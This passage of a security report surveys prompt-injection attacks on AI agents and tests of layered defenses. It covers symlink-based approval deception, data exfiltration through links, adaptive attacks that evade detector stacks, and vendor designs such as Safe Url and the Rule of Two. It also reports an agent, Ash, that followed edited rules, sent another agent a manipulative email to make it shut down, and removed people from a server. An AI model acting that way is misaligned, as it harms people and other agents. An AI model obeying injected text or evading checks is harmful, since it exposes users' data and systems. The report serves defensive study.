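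The researcher later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. On one of them, a security test day, Ash was supposed to make other agents shut down. When the researcher reminded Ash to check the constitution, Ash sent another agent a manipulative email to try to get it to shut down. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed people from the server when asked to enforce it. Ash also sent other agents the link to the constitution without being asked, which could have spread the researcher's rules further.

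Agents in the same study resisted much cruder attempts to claim authority. One refused instructions in encoded text, an image and fake configuration commands, and replied that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". Ash accepted the constitution without such tags because it had helped write the document and its memory referred to it.

The software controls played little part in this. Ash ran in an isolated virtual machine, which protected other computers but not Ash's rules, and the researchers had placed no limits on its tools. GitHub correctly let the document's editor change it. No control was designed to restrict who could change the agent's rules, so this is best classified as an uncovered gap. Ash's willingness to remove people and manipulate another agent was also a failure of judgment.

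Shapira and colleagues don't report a fix. An owner could save an approved copy of the rules instead of a link to them, and have code outside the agent reject any change the owner hasn't approved. Later edits on GitHub would then have no effect.

### GhostApproval

In July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* reported a weakness involving approval prompts in six coding assistants. A malicious project can contain a symbolic link, a file name that leads to a different file. The link has a harmless name but leads to a sensitive file elsewhere on the programmer's computer. If the assistant follows the project's instructions to edit the harmless-looking file, it changes the sensitive one.

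The problem was clearest in Anthropic's Claude Code. The model wrote in its reasoning that the name led to a different settings file, but Claude Code asked the user only, "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" A user could read this question carefully, approve a change that seemed harmless, and give an attacker access to the computer.

Copying the tool call's details into the prompt, as Hossain and colleagues recommend, wouldn't have been enough, because the prompt already showed the same name as the tool call. The software also needed to check where the link led and show the user that location.

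Anthropic initially told Wiz that the attack was outside its threat model. The user had confirmed that the folder was trustworthy and then approved the edit, so on this view every defense worked as designed and the user made the mistake. Wiz replies that consent requires accurate information. Wiz has the better argument, because the approval prompt left out the fact that made the edit dangerous.

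Other products had simpler, single-layer failures in how they handled approval. Windsurf and Amazon Q changed the file first and let the user undo the change afterward, and Augment didn't ask for approval at all.

Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed their products. As of July 8, Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the report but had not announced a fix. Current versions of Claude Code warn the user about such links. Anthropic says it released the warning in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz reported the problem, but Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected.

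### The five cases compared

| Case | Software control | Human-style defense | Assumption that failed | What changed | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak | Link filter, list of approved image servers | Injection classifier, sources shown to the reader | Approved servers don't relay data, and Copilot names its sources | Microsoft strips some links and images from outside content | Two single-layer failures, then interface failures |
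| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine, network allowlist | Model's skepticism, warnings to users | Data sent to Anthropic stays with the user | A proxy accepts only the session's own token | Interface failure after the model was deceived |
| Pasted prompt | None that blocked the request | Employee's and model's judgment | The user has checked what the user submits | No specific repair reported | Interface failure |
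| Editable constitution | Isolated virtual machine | Ash's judgment | The rules stay as Ash agreed to them | No repair reported | Uncovered gap |
| GhostApproval | Limits on which files the agent can edit | Approval prompt | The file named in the prompt is the one that changes | Three companies fixed it, and Claude Code now warns users | Interface failure if the prompt came first, otherwise single-layer |

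None of these attacks succeeded while every defense worked as designed, though Claude Code's prompt comes closest if one accepts Anthropic's description of the design. In EchoLeak, Cowork and the constitution, the model followed a stranger's text, and in the exercise at Anthropic a person did. Software controls exist because such deception is likely. The interface failures matter because they affected the controls that should have limited the damage.

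The fixes for Cowork and GhostApproval each gave a check information it had lacked, either whose session a request came from or which file an edit would change. Neither fix made the model or the user more skeptical.

### Ordinary mistakes

A skeptic could reply that these cases are unusual and that most trouble with agents has more ordinary causes, and there is good evidence for this. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an assistant that could leak a company's documents by opening a web address containing the data. Administrators could turn off web search, but this left the tool for opening addresses active, and the assistant could use it without any check or request for approval. The company lacked one control it needed, and Atlassian still had not supplied it more than two months after PromptArmor's report.

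Anthropic describes three equally plain flaws in Claude Code. The program prompted users to say whether they trusted a folder but processed some of the folder's settings before they answered, so an attacker's code could run first. The fix was to delay processing those settings until the user answered.

Criminals also use ordinary flaws. According to openmatter, in *Industry Updates*, attackers exploited Langflow, a platform for building agents, from June 25, 2026. Because a permission check was missing, a logged-in user could run another user's processes by substituting that person's ID, and so reach the data and credentials those processes used. The attackers did not have to deceive an agent. By contrast, researchers produced all five cases in the table, and none is known to have harmed a customer.

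AI agents can cause damage without an attacker. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 such cases. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a file during a routine review, so it read the computer's stored variables instead and leaked live passwords. These cases show that agents need limits even without attackers. Because they aren't attacks, they don't show what share of attacks are interface failures.

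The classification is debatable. Someone could call the Rovo leak an interface failure, because the setting turned off web search, as its name indicated, but administrators assumed it also blocked outside websites. By contrast, Reddy and Gujral connect the last step of EchoLeak with server-side request forgery, a well-known web flaw in which a server fetches an address on an attacker's behalf. A reviewer might have found that flaw by testing the Teams service alone.

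The same difficulty affects broader claims about agents. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, argues that four attacks published within about ten days in July share one pattern. In one, Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, treated a click as a sign that the user wanted a task done but didn't check whether the click was real, so another extension could fake one and have Claude read the user's mail. The attack involves both a human signal and software, but a missing check in one program explains it just as well as an interaction between the two.

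### What disclosures can't show

Researchers choose which attacks to publish, and a clever attack that gets through several defenses attracts more attention than one that exploits a forgotten setting. Suppose 1,000 attacks succeed in a year, and 50 of them are interface failures. If researchers publish 40 percent of the interface failures and 2 percent of the others, readers will see 20 interface failures and 19 other attacks. Interface failures would make up about half of the published cases but only 5 percent of all successful attacks.

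Many of the publishers, including Aim Labs, Wiz, PromptArmor and Cyera, also sell security products or belong to companies that do. This affects what they look for and how they describe it, but it doesn't make their findings false, and vendors confirmed several of them.

Severity scores don't settle the question either, because raters disagree. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft gave the lower rating to a later Copilot flaw that combined a prompt injection with two familiar web flaws. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Varonis, which discovered the flaw, called it critical, while Microsoft gave it a medium score of 6.5 because the victim had to click on something.

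Incident databases can make it hard to tell demonstrations from attacks. OECD's *GhostApproval Symlink Flaw Enables Remote Code Execution via AI Coding Assistants* (2026) is an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, but it describes what researchers found and what attackers could do. A count of such entries would reflect how much researchers publish as well as how much harm occurs.

The public record probably also misses successful attacks. Anthropic points out that once a malicious tool result misleads an agent, the log may show only a successful, authorized request. In a 2025 attack called ShadowLeak, hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's research agent send private information to an outside website. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and network might have had no record of it.

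## What happens when defenses are combined and tested?

Some combinations stop attacks that each defense alone would miss, but others mostly prevent the agent from doing its work. In a comparison of 66 configurations, a pair of simple defenses cut the attack success rate from 13.3 to 0.4 percent, and the agent could still complete most ordinary tasks. With a stack of four defenses, every attack failed, but the agent completed only 5 percent of the tasks. Attackers who knew the defenses did equally well against the pair and the stack.

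### Two defenses or four

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DefenseComposer*, implemented 13 defenses. Nine change or filter the text that the model reads, two clean the results that tools return, one restricts the available tools, and one checks each proposed tool call. There are 19,045 ways to arrange one to four of them in order, so the researchers sampled 13 single defenses, 27 pairs, 20 triples and five stacks of four, plus an undefended agent. They tested each configuration on AgentDojo tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 40 runs without an attack and 240 with a fixed attack. Further experiments brought the total to 26,222 runs.

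Six of the defenses matter most here. The Delimiters defense marks where outside content begins and ends, and Spotlighting inserts markers into the content itself. ToolFilter limits the agent to tools chosen for the task. PromptArmor neutralizes suspicious text in tool results, CommandSans removes text that looks like a command, and TaskShield checks proposed tool calls against the user's request.

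| Defense | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% |
| Delimiters | 92.5% | 11.2% |
| ToolFilter | 52.5% | 4.2% |
| Delimiters and ToolFilter | 77.5% | 0.4% |
| Spotlighting | 67.5% | 2.5% |
| PromptArmor | 72.5% | 9.2% |
| TaskShield | 57.5% | 0.8% |
| CommandSans | 72.5% | 8.8% |
| Spotlighting, PromptArmor, TaskShield and CommandSans | 5.0% | 0.0% |

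Delimiters helps the model judge what it reads, while ToolFilter limits what a deceived model can do. With neither defense, 32 of the 240 attacks succeeded. With ToolFilter alone, 10 succeeded, and with Delimiters alone, 27 did. When the two were combined, only one attack succeeded, compared with the about eight expected if their failures were independent (32 × 10/32 × 27/32).

Chen and colleagues singled out this pair for its good results, so luck may have contributed to them. When they doubled the number of runs, attack success stayed at 0.4 percent, but the defended agent completed only 70.0 percent of tasks, compared with 78.8 percent for the undefended agent. With two other models, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the defended agent's completion rate was 15 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's.

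Most pairs gained much less. In 13 mixed pairs, which combined a text defense with a tool restriction or an action check, attacks succeeded 1.7 percent of the time on average. In 13 text-only pairs, the average was 7.1 percent. But the stronger defense in each pair provided nearly all of this protection by itself. Adding the second lowered attack success by an average of 0.5 percentage points in the mixed pairs and 0.3 in the text-only pairs. Task completion was also 16.0 points lower in the mixed pairs and 19.8 points lower in the text-only pairs than with whichever defense allowed more tasks to be completed when used alone.

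One way to express the trade is to count the failed tasks for each attack prevented. If *q* is the share of tasks that an attacker targets, *u* the completion rate and *s* the attack success rate, with 0 for the undefended agent and 1 for the defended one, the number is

(*u*₀ − *u*₁) / (*q*(*s*₀ − *s*₁)).

If an attacker targets one task in 1,000, the results from the doubled sample imply that Delimiters and ToolFilter cause about 700 additional task failures for each attack prevented, and the four-defense stack causes about 5,600. A company might accept 700 failed tasks to prevent a large fraudulent payment, but not to prevent an unwanted calendar entry.

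The tradeoff between security and task completion gets worse as models improve. Fixed attacks succeeded only 0.8 percent of the time against an undefended agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Delimiters and ToolFilter had almost nothing to prevent, but they still reduced task completion by 15 percentage points.

### Attacks tailored to each stack

Chen and colleagues then wrote attacks knowing which defenses were in place and in what order, and ran 100 against each of three stacks. Eight attacks succeeded against Delimiters and ToolFilter, eight against the four-defense stack, and 11 against TaskShield and CommandSans. With samples this small, eight successes are compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 15 percent. Still, the four-defense stack kept the agent from doing most of its work and showed no advantage over Delimiters and ToolFilter.

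When the same messages were sent to an undefended agent, those aimed at the simple pair succeeded 18 times and those aimed at the stack of four succeeded 14 times. The defenses therefore seem to have helped somewhat, but far less than the near-zero success rates for fixed attacks suggest.

An automated search also got past all three stacks. It used a model that was given details of the stack and could try up to five messages per task, adjusting after each result. The search succeeded on one task in ten against the simple pair, the same share against the stack of four, and one in eight against TaskShield and CommandSans. Its messages often looked like ordinary data, such as new billing details or an updated contact link, so the cleaners had no obvious command to remove.

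The message that beat the four-defense stack failed against an undefended agent. The researchers explain that the search had optimized it for text that the defenses had already altered. This is a single case, but it suggests that a defense can occasionally help an attack work.

### How one defense breaks another

Each of the four defenses, used alone, makes the agent fail some tasks, so combining them should make it fail more. If these failures were independent, the agent would have completed about 40 percent of the tasks with all four defenses in place, but it completed only two of 40 (5 percent).

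To find out why, three of the researchers compared each of the 38 failures with runs of the individual defenses and smaller stacks on the same task. In 18 cases, no defense caused the failure alone, but the full stack did. In 12 more, one defense had changed or removed information that another needed. Interactions between defenses therefore account for 30 of the 38 failures, or 79 percent. Six others matched a failure that a single defense caused on its own, and the last two were unclear.

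The most common symptom was a malformed tool call. After the defenses changed the text that the model read, the model named its next tool in a format the software couldn't parse. Completion rates depended heavily on the model. The same stack completed 47.5 percent of tasks with Qwen-Max and 50.0 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the 5 percent figure is an extreme case.

In separate experiments with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, researchers traced particular interactions step by step. In one, the agent had to add text to a file whose identifier was "3". Spotlighting attached an eight-character marker to the identifier, as it does to other outside text. The agent passed the altered identifier to the file tool, which could not find the file. When the researchers stopped marking file identifiers, the agent wrote to the file.

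The order of the defenses can matter too. In another task, the agent had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. CommandSans skips text shorter than eight characters, so it would normally leave this title unchanged. But Spotlighting ran first and lengthened the title, and CommandSans then removed "Help" because it looked like an instruction. The agent wrote only "me". With the order reversed, the agent copied the title correctly in all four runs.

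A defense can also lack information that the agent has. A user asked the agent to post a message to the Slack channel with the most members. The agent read the membership lists of four channels and chose the right one. TaskShield blocked the message because it hadn't been given the lists and couldn't verify the choice. The task succeeded once the researchers gave TaskShield the original request, the lists and the details of the lookups. When they removed only the lists, TaskShield blocked the message again. The same failure occurred with TaskShield alone, so it isn't strictly a result of combining defenses. A company would have this problem whenever its action checker gets less information than the agent.

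These cases resemble interface failures, except that the user's task fails instead of an attack succeeding. Spotlighting marks outside text as intended, and the file tool correctly rejects an identifier that doesn't exist. The task fails because the file tool needs the exact identifier and Spotlighting doesn't preserve it.

### Repairing a stack

One repair raised the four-defense stack's completion rate from 5.0 to 35.0 percent. After the cleaners edited a tool result, the repaired software kept a record of which source and field each piece of text came from and passed it to the later defenses. Completion under attack rose from 7.1 to 34.6 percent, and none of the fixed attacks succeeded.

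The repaired stack still completed less than half as many tasks as an undefended agent, and fewer than any of its four defenses alone. It was tested only against fixed attacks, so the results don't show whether the restored information also helps an informed attacker. Records of this kind also can't recover lost content. In two other cases, an earlier defense had deleted values the task required, so passing on their source didn't help.

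Chen and colleagues turned their findings into 11 rules, such as preserving the user's original request wherever a defense makes a decision, and protecting identifiers from rewriting. They gave the rules to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, and had it repair six pairs that they hadn't used to develop the rules:

| Version of the six pairs | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
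| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 66.7% | 60.1% |
| Repaired with access to the source code | 85.4% | 71.9% |
| Repaired with the 11 rules as well | 100.0% | 87.2% |

Without the rules, Codex reduced one pair of defenses' completion rate from 100 to 71.4 percent. The experiment used only eight tasks, and no attacks succeeded even against the original pairs. So although it shows that an engineer or a coding agent can remove much of the interference between defenses, it can't show that the repaired pairs are more secure.

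### CaMeL on the same tasks

Chen and colleagues also ran CaMeL, which enforces a plan written before the agent reads any outside text. CaMeL completed 30.0 percent of tasks when it was not attacked, and it used 4.86 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. In the attacked runs, no attack succeeded and CaMeL made no call that could change anything, such as sending a message or editing a file. The simple pair made such a call, or let an attack succeed, in 47.9 percent of its attacked runs.

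The measure counts every change, including the ones the user asked for, so this doesn't mean that the pair did harm in nearly half of the runs. An agent that scores zero has also sent none of the messages and edited none of the files that its user wanted. The 27.1 percent of tasks that CaMeL completed under attack must therefore have required only reading.

Narisetty and colleagues reported much better results for CaMeL, which completed 77 percent of tasks in their tests. The choice of model may explain much of the difference, because CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program in advance. The DefenseComposer study did not run tailored attacks against CaMeL, so it can't show whether CaMeL's guarantee would have held up better than the pair's 8 percent. Agents that combined Spotlighting with Progent let no attacks succeed, but they too completed few tasks (35.0 percent).

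### A filter on the chatbot's replies

A much simpler control did very well in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026). A chatbot's hidden instructions contained three secrets, including a login token. A second model tried to extract them by sending ten messages per round, reading the replies, and developing its most successful messages further in the next round. Both models were Gemini 2.5 Pro with safety filters off.

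The study scored each reply from 0 to 1 and added 0.30 for every secret it contained. Each defense that worked by instructing the model or screening incoming messages eventually allowed a reply with a score of at least 0.9:

| Defense | Round of the first severe leak |
| --- | --- |
| Screening of incoming messages | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
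| A stated ranking of instructions | 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 |

The exception was output filtering, in which ordinary code compared each reply with the hidden instructions and blocked any reply that repeated part of them. Nothing leaked in three runs of 5,000 attacks each. A stack of all the defenses, including the filter, also leaked nothing.

The researchers then removed the filter from the full stack. In 5,000 attacks, 23 replies leaked something, and the highest score was 0.10. Deep and colleagues conclude that layers which rely on the model can limit how severe a leak is but can't prevent one. Under their scoring, though, a reply that contained even one secret would have scored at least 0.30. The remaining layers therefore kept all three secrets out of every reply, at least in any form the scoring could detect, although each layer had failed to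 do so alone. This is decent evidence for layering, but it comes from only one run.

The filter's perfect record is less impressive than it looks, because the filter and the scoring both search for exact text from the hidden instructions. The filter therefore blocks nearly anything that would count as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that neither would detect a secret that the model had reworded, encoded or spelled out letter by letter. They also saw attacks that revealed information about a secret through changes in the model's refusals, without the model ever stating it. The study didn't measure how often the filter blocked harmless replies. The lead researchers' company, Swept AI, sells this kind of testing.

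The filter suits a narrow problem where the defender knows the exact text to protect and that text can leak through only one channel. Neither condition holds for an email assistant. Nobody can list every confidential sentence in a mailbox, and the assistant is supposed to repeat some of them to the right people.

### What each control could see

*INFUSE*, published in October 2026, seems to point the other way. In its tests, Meta-SecAlign, which trains the model itself to ignore instructions in outside data, cut attack success from 25.8 to 11.5 percent on a smaller Llama model and from 29.6 to 7.8 percent on a larger one. Two software controls, the simplified, command-line versions of CaMeL and Progent, did not measurably reduce attack success.

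The agents read files, edited code and installed packages with free-form shell commands. The simplified controls broke each command into parts and compared them with a policy based on the user's task. Many of the attacks were requests for routine programming edits, such as lowering a version number or adding a file to the list that version control ignores. A policy that lets the agent edit project files will usually allow these edits.

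The full CaMeL might have detected the difference because it records where each value came from, information that a shell command doesn't include. By the time the control checked the command, the model had already read the malicious file and turned its contents into an ordinary edit. Meta-SecAlign acted earlier, when the attack was still visible as an instruction inside a file.

The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A control worked well when it could see whatever distinguished an attack from normal work:

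| Control | What it could see | What it couldn't see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output filter in Deep and colleagues' study | The reply and the exact text to protect | A reworded or encoded secret |
| Simplified CaMeL and Progent in *INFUSE* | The shell command and a policy based on the task | Whose words had led to the command |
| Meta-SecAlign in *INFUSE* | The file's contents, including the malicious instruction | Whether a plausible claim in the file was true |
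| TaskShield in Chen and colleagues' study | The proposed call and the user's request | The membership lists that justified the call |

The attackers also differed. *INFUSE* used fixed attacks, which favor defenses that rely on the model. Adding a reminder to ignore outside instructions reduced attack success from 58.2 to 14.3 percent on a set of especially vulnerable tasks. Similar reminders failed against Deep and colleagues' attacker, which could keep revising its messages. The worst score for their defense with security rules at both ends of the prompt was 0.05 after 25 rounds, but 0.95 by round 277. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks also nearly always defeated Meta-SecAlign.

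The simplified software controls also had drawbacks. Progent's version cut the task completion rate by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models for which the researchers measured it. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, attack success rose from 6.5 to 27.1 percent with Progent, and *INFUSE* doesn't establish why.

Training a model to ignore instructions can even backfire when the right response depends on what the user has allowed. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested emails that claimed the user had authorized the assistant to send something. When the user had allowed only reading, SecAlign's training made unauthorized sending more common. A classifier called Prompt Guard 2 was little better than chance at telling the manipulative emails from nearly identical harmless ones, scoring 0.59 where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.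 Software can easily prevent unauthorized sending by withholding the send function when the user has allowed only reading.

### Stacked detectors against hundreds of people

Automated attackers may miss tricks that people would find. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public competition in which 839 people tried to make an email assistant send an unauthorized message. Participants knew which defenses they faced. In the main phase, these were Spotlighting, a text classifier, a language model acting as a judge, and TaskTracker, which checks a model's internal activity for signs that it has drifted from its task.

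The researchers counted the share of teams that eventually succeeded. On the last of the competition's four levels, the attacker also had to steal a figure from another email. When the assistant ran GPT-4o-mini, the full stack did best there:

| Defense | Teams that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Text classifier | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% |
| Language model as judge | 31.8% |
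| All four | 16.6% |

If the four defenses failed independently, multiplying their separate rates suggests that about 4 percent of teams would get through the stack. Roughly four times as many did. Skill probably explains part of the gap, since a team that can beat one defense is more likely to beat the others. Even so, teams succeeded against the stack only half as often as against the best single defense.

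The competition also showed why combining defenses works. About 19 percent of the submissions that a detector caught would have made the assistant call the send function, but only 4 percent of those that reached the assistant undetected did so. Messages subtle enough to pass the detectors were often too subtle to influence the model, so attackers had to satisfy two conflicting demands. Fewer than 1 percent of all submissions succeeded completely.

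In a second phase, which used only two of the four levels, the researchers strengthened the defenses and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Nobody beat the full stack of defenses on GPT-4o-mini, but the researchers changed many things at once, so the result can't show which change mattered.

The attacks people wrote in the competition also got past defenses that had looked strong elsewhere. Meta-SecAlign let through fewer than 5 percent of attacks on older benchmarks but 32 percent of a set from the competition.

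All the defenses in the competition tried to recognize an attack or keep the model on task. None limited where the assistant could send mail. Every successful attack sent a message to an address the organizers had chosen, so an allowlist without that address would have stopped them all. The competition is good evidence about combining detectors, but it didn't test a detector together with a software control.

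### Callbacks and real users

Most of these tests combine defenses that process text with defenses that check tool calls. None of the 13 defenses in Chen and colleagues' study was a sandbox, a callback or a request for human approval. A few other experiments include one of these missing defenses.

Some tests used human attackers. For *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) invited experts to attack an email agent protected by that defense alone. The experts could read the agent's source code, but not the trained model behind the defense. Only one of 360 submissions succeeded without giving the AI an explicit instruction. Chen and colleagues' later automated search used messages that looked like ordinary data to get past combined defenses that included CommandSans.

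Other studies had real people as users. Li and colleagues compared warnings for people who worked with compromised agents, but didn't vary the software controls. Technical experts were often easier to deceive than other participants, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output. In the live study by Shapira and colleagues, agents checked a suspicious claim with a person, but they used the same platform, which the attacker might have controlled.

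Asking the user can itself create an opening. Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *ASPI*, removed one necessary detail, such as a recipient, from each of 728 AgentDojo scenarios, so that the agent had to ask for it. They then compared an attack hidden in an ordinary tool result with the same attack hidden in the answer to the agent's question:

| Model | Attack in a tool result | Attack in the answer |
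| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Near zero | Near zero |

The agents had asked for the information and expected to need it, so most treated whatever came with it as part of the task. They often completed both the user's request and the attacker's goal. Defenses helped only partly. On Gemini 3 Flash, filtering suspicious text reduced the rate from 35.7 percent to 27.0 percent, and restricting tools reduced it to 23.9 percent. Sehwag and colleagues tested these two defenses separately, so the effect of combining them is unknown.

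The user in this experiment was another language model, and the attacker could alter its reply on the way to the agent. A callback over a channel the attacker doesn't control would prevent that. But a real user might paste a stranger's text into an answer, and the agent would have the same reason to trust it. Asking more questions can therefore make an agent less safe, because an agent that safely ignores instructions in an email may obey them in a user's reply.

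Only a few experiments tested a software control and a person's judgment on the same request. The permission gateway in Boots' work stopped every unauthorized request the agents made, but no people took part. In Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, human approval would have added almost nothing to the automated check, and the testers had no way to call anyone. None of these studies kept the agent and its software controls the same while comparing results with and without a callback to a contact registered in advance.

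## How do published designs divide the work between the two kinds of defense?

Most published designs let the model choose what to do but use ordinary code to allow or block a few dangerous actions, such as payments and messages to outsiders. When the code's rules don't resolve a case, a person usually decides. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all described versions of this design since 2025. The companies explain their reasoning but don't report how often attacks succeed, so the designs can be compared mainly by what each one leaves to the model.

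### Sources, sinks and Safe Url

OpenAI analyzes an agent by looking for two things an attacker needs, a source and a sink. A source is a way to influence the agent, such as a web page it reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending data to a third party. Developers who can't reliably recognize a malicious source can still guard the sink.

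Most attacks that OpenAI sees against ChatGPT try to make it send secret information from a conversation to a third party. OpenAI says the model usually refuses because of its training. To cover the cases where an attacker does persuade the model, a control called Safe Url checks web addresses before the agent loads them, since an address can carry private data to the site's owner.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how the control works:

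1. A crawler, which is a program that explores the web as a search engine does, records public addresses. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When the agent wants to load an address, software checks whether the crawler has seen that exact address.
3. If it has, the agent loads the page.
4. If it hasn't, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the address may contain information from the conversation.

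An address that the crawler found independently is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, whatever persuaded the agent to open it, so the software doesn't have to judge whether the page is deceptive. OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites but found it inadequate because many legitimate sites redirect visitors to other sites. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, and people would learn to click through them.

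Safe Url covers only leaks through the URL, so a page can still deceive the agent or the user. Johann Rehberger reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in 2023. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he calls Safe Url a significant improvement but "not a solved problem", because small amounts of information can still get out. It also protects only the products that use it, and Rehberger found that OpenAI had left an earlier version out of its macOS and iOS apps.

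Anthropic had a similar rule for Claude's chat product, which could open only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned. Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul found an exception for links on pages Claude had already opened, and used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer. The failure had a specific cause, and Anthropic fixed it by removing the exception.

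OpenAI also offers a stricter setting, *Lockdown Mode*, that closes most of the sinks. When it is on, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, and its deep research and agent features don't work. OpenAI says in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* that most users don't need it. Willison likes the setting because no model decides whether the limits apply, but he infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief. Even in Lockdown Mode, connected apps may still leak data, and a malicious file can still make an answer wrong.

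### Google's hybrid of rules and judgment

Google uses both fixed rules and a model's judgment to secure its agents. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) argue in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* that neither is enough alone, because rules lack the context to tell good actions from bad ones and models can be manipulated.

The first layer is a policy engine, ordinary code that intercepts each action before it happens. The engine allows the action, blocks it, or requires the user's approval, depending on how risky the action is, whether it involves money, and what the agent did earlier. In one example, it blocks every purchase over $500 and requires approval for purchases between $100 and $500. In another, it requires approval before the agent can email outsiders just after reading data from a known suspicious source.

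Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that such rules are hard to write for a wide range of actions. An agent that reads a document and then sends an email may be sending the summary its user wanted or leaking the document to an attacker, and a simple rule can't distinguish the two cases.

The second layer uses models to supply some of the missing context. Google trains the main model on attacks and adds classifiers that look for signs of manipulation. Another model can examine the agent's plan and estimate how likely it is to cause harm. If the estimate is high, the system can send the plan to a reviewer or apply stricter rules, but a low estimate can't remove the $500 block.

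More recent advice from Google depends less on the model. Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, describe an agent that handles refunds. A customer with a $149 order demands $10,000. The developer could tell the model never to refund more than the order total, but Saboo and Dong call such an instruction a soft constraint that an injection or a model update can defeat. They assume that somebody will trick the model and put three controls outside it:

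- The agent signs each change to the database with its own key, and the database checks the signature.
- Any code that the agent writes runs in a sandbox without network access.
- A gateway checks incoming requests and outgoing actions against fixed rules, including a limit on refunds.

Some lies get past all three layers, although Saboo and Dong write that "each layer covers what the others cannot". If a customer falsely claims that a $149 order arrived damaged and the agent believes it, the agent will sign a $149 refund. The signature is valid, the sandbox is irrelevant and the amount is within the limit. The company loses $149 instead of $10,000, but only better judgment or a requirement for evidence of damage could prevent the $149 loss.

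### Meta's Rule of Two

Google's policy engine examines individual actions. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) instead limits what an agent can do in a whole session, meaning the period in which it keeps the same context. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
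- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta and a similarly named policy for Chromium, the software behind the Chrome browser. It is broader than the trifecta because its third property includes making changes as well as communicating. An agent can do harm by deleting a company's files, even if no data leaves the company.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. The assistant has all three properties, so a spam message could make it forward private mail to an attacker. A developer can remove any one of them. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

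An agent's properties can also change during a session. For example, it can research a problem on the open web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. A malicious page may still influence its later work, but the agent can't send out what it finds in those systems.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision through human approval or another reliable check. This is the rule's main weakness, because many useful tasks need all three, and people approve harmful actions too readily when they see many approval requests. Meta gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning. It also recognizes that approval is disruptive or ineffective for agents that work in the background, and hopes that other models can eventually supervise them.

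### Two patterns that restrict what the model reads and writes

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects. The paper describes six ways to achieve this, including the separation of planning from reading that CaMeL uses. Two of the others leave the model little to decide.

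In the action-selector pattern, the model only translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions. A customer service agent might send customers a link to their last order or direct them to the password settings. The results go straight to the customer and never return to the model, so nothing in them can influence its next choice. But the developer has to anticipate every useful action. For an assistant that organizes files, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find that the pattern gives up most of the benefit of using a language model.

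The map-reduce pattern lets models read untrusted documents but restricts their answers. Suppose a user wants an agent to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to accounting. With a plain agent, one malicious file could contain instructions to read other files and send them to an attacker. The pattern instead gives each file to a separate model that has no harmful tools and can answer only yes or no to whether the file is an invoice. Another model then writes and sends the email for the files marked yes. The protection depends on that model seeing only the yes-or-no answers, because the text of a file could contain malicious instructions.

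A malicious file can now do little more than get classified as an invoice. A criminal could do the same with a realistic fake invoice, so somebody still has to check whether the company owes the money.

These restrictions can remove information the agent needs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' safest design for a coding agent hides outside documentation and shows the agent only a formal list of functions, with names limited to perhaps 30 characters. An injection is unlikely to get through, but the agent also loses the explanations and examples that programmers use. The researchers conclude that general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend building agents for specific jobs and combining several patterns.

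| Design | What the model decides | What ordinary code decides | What a person decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
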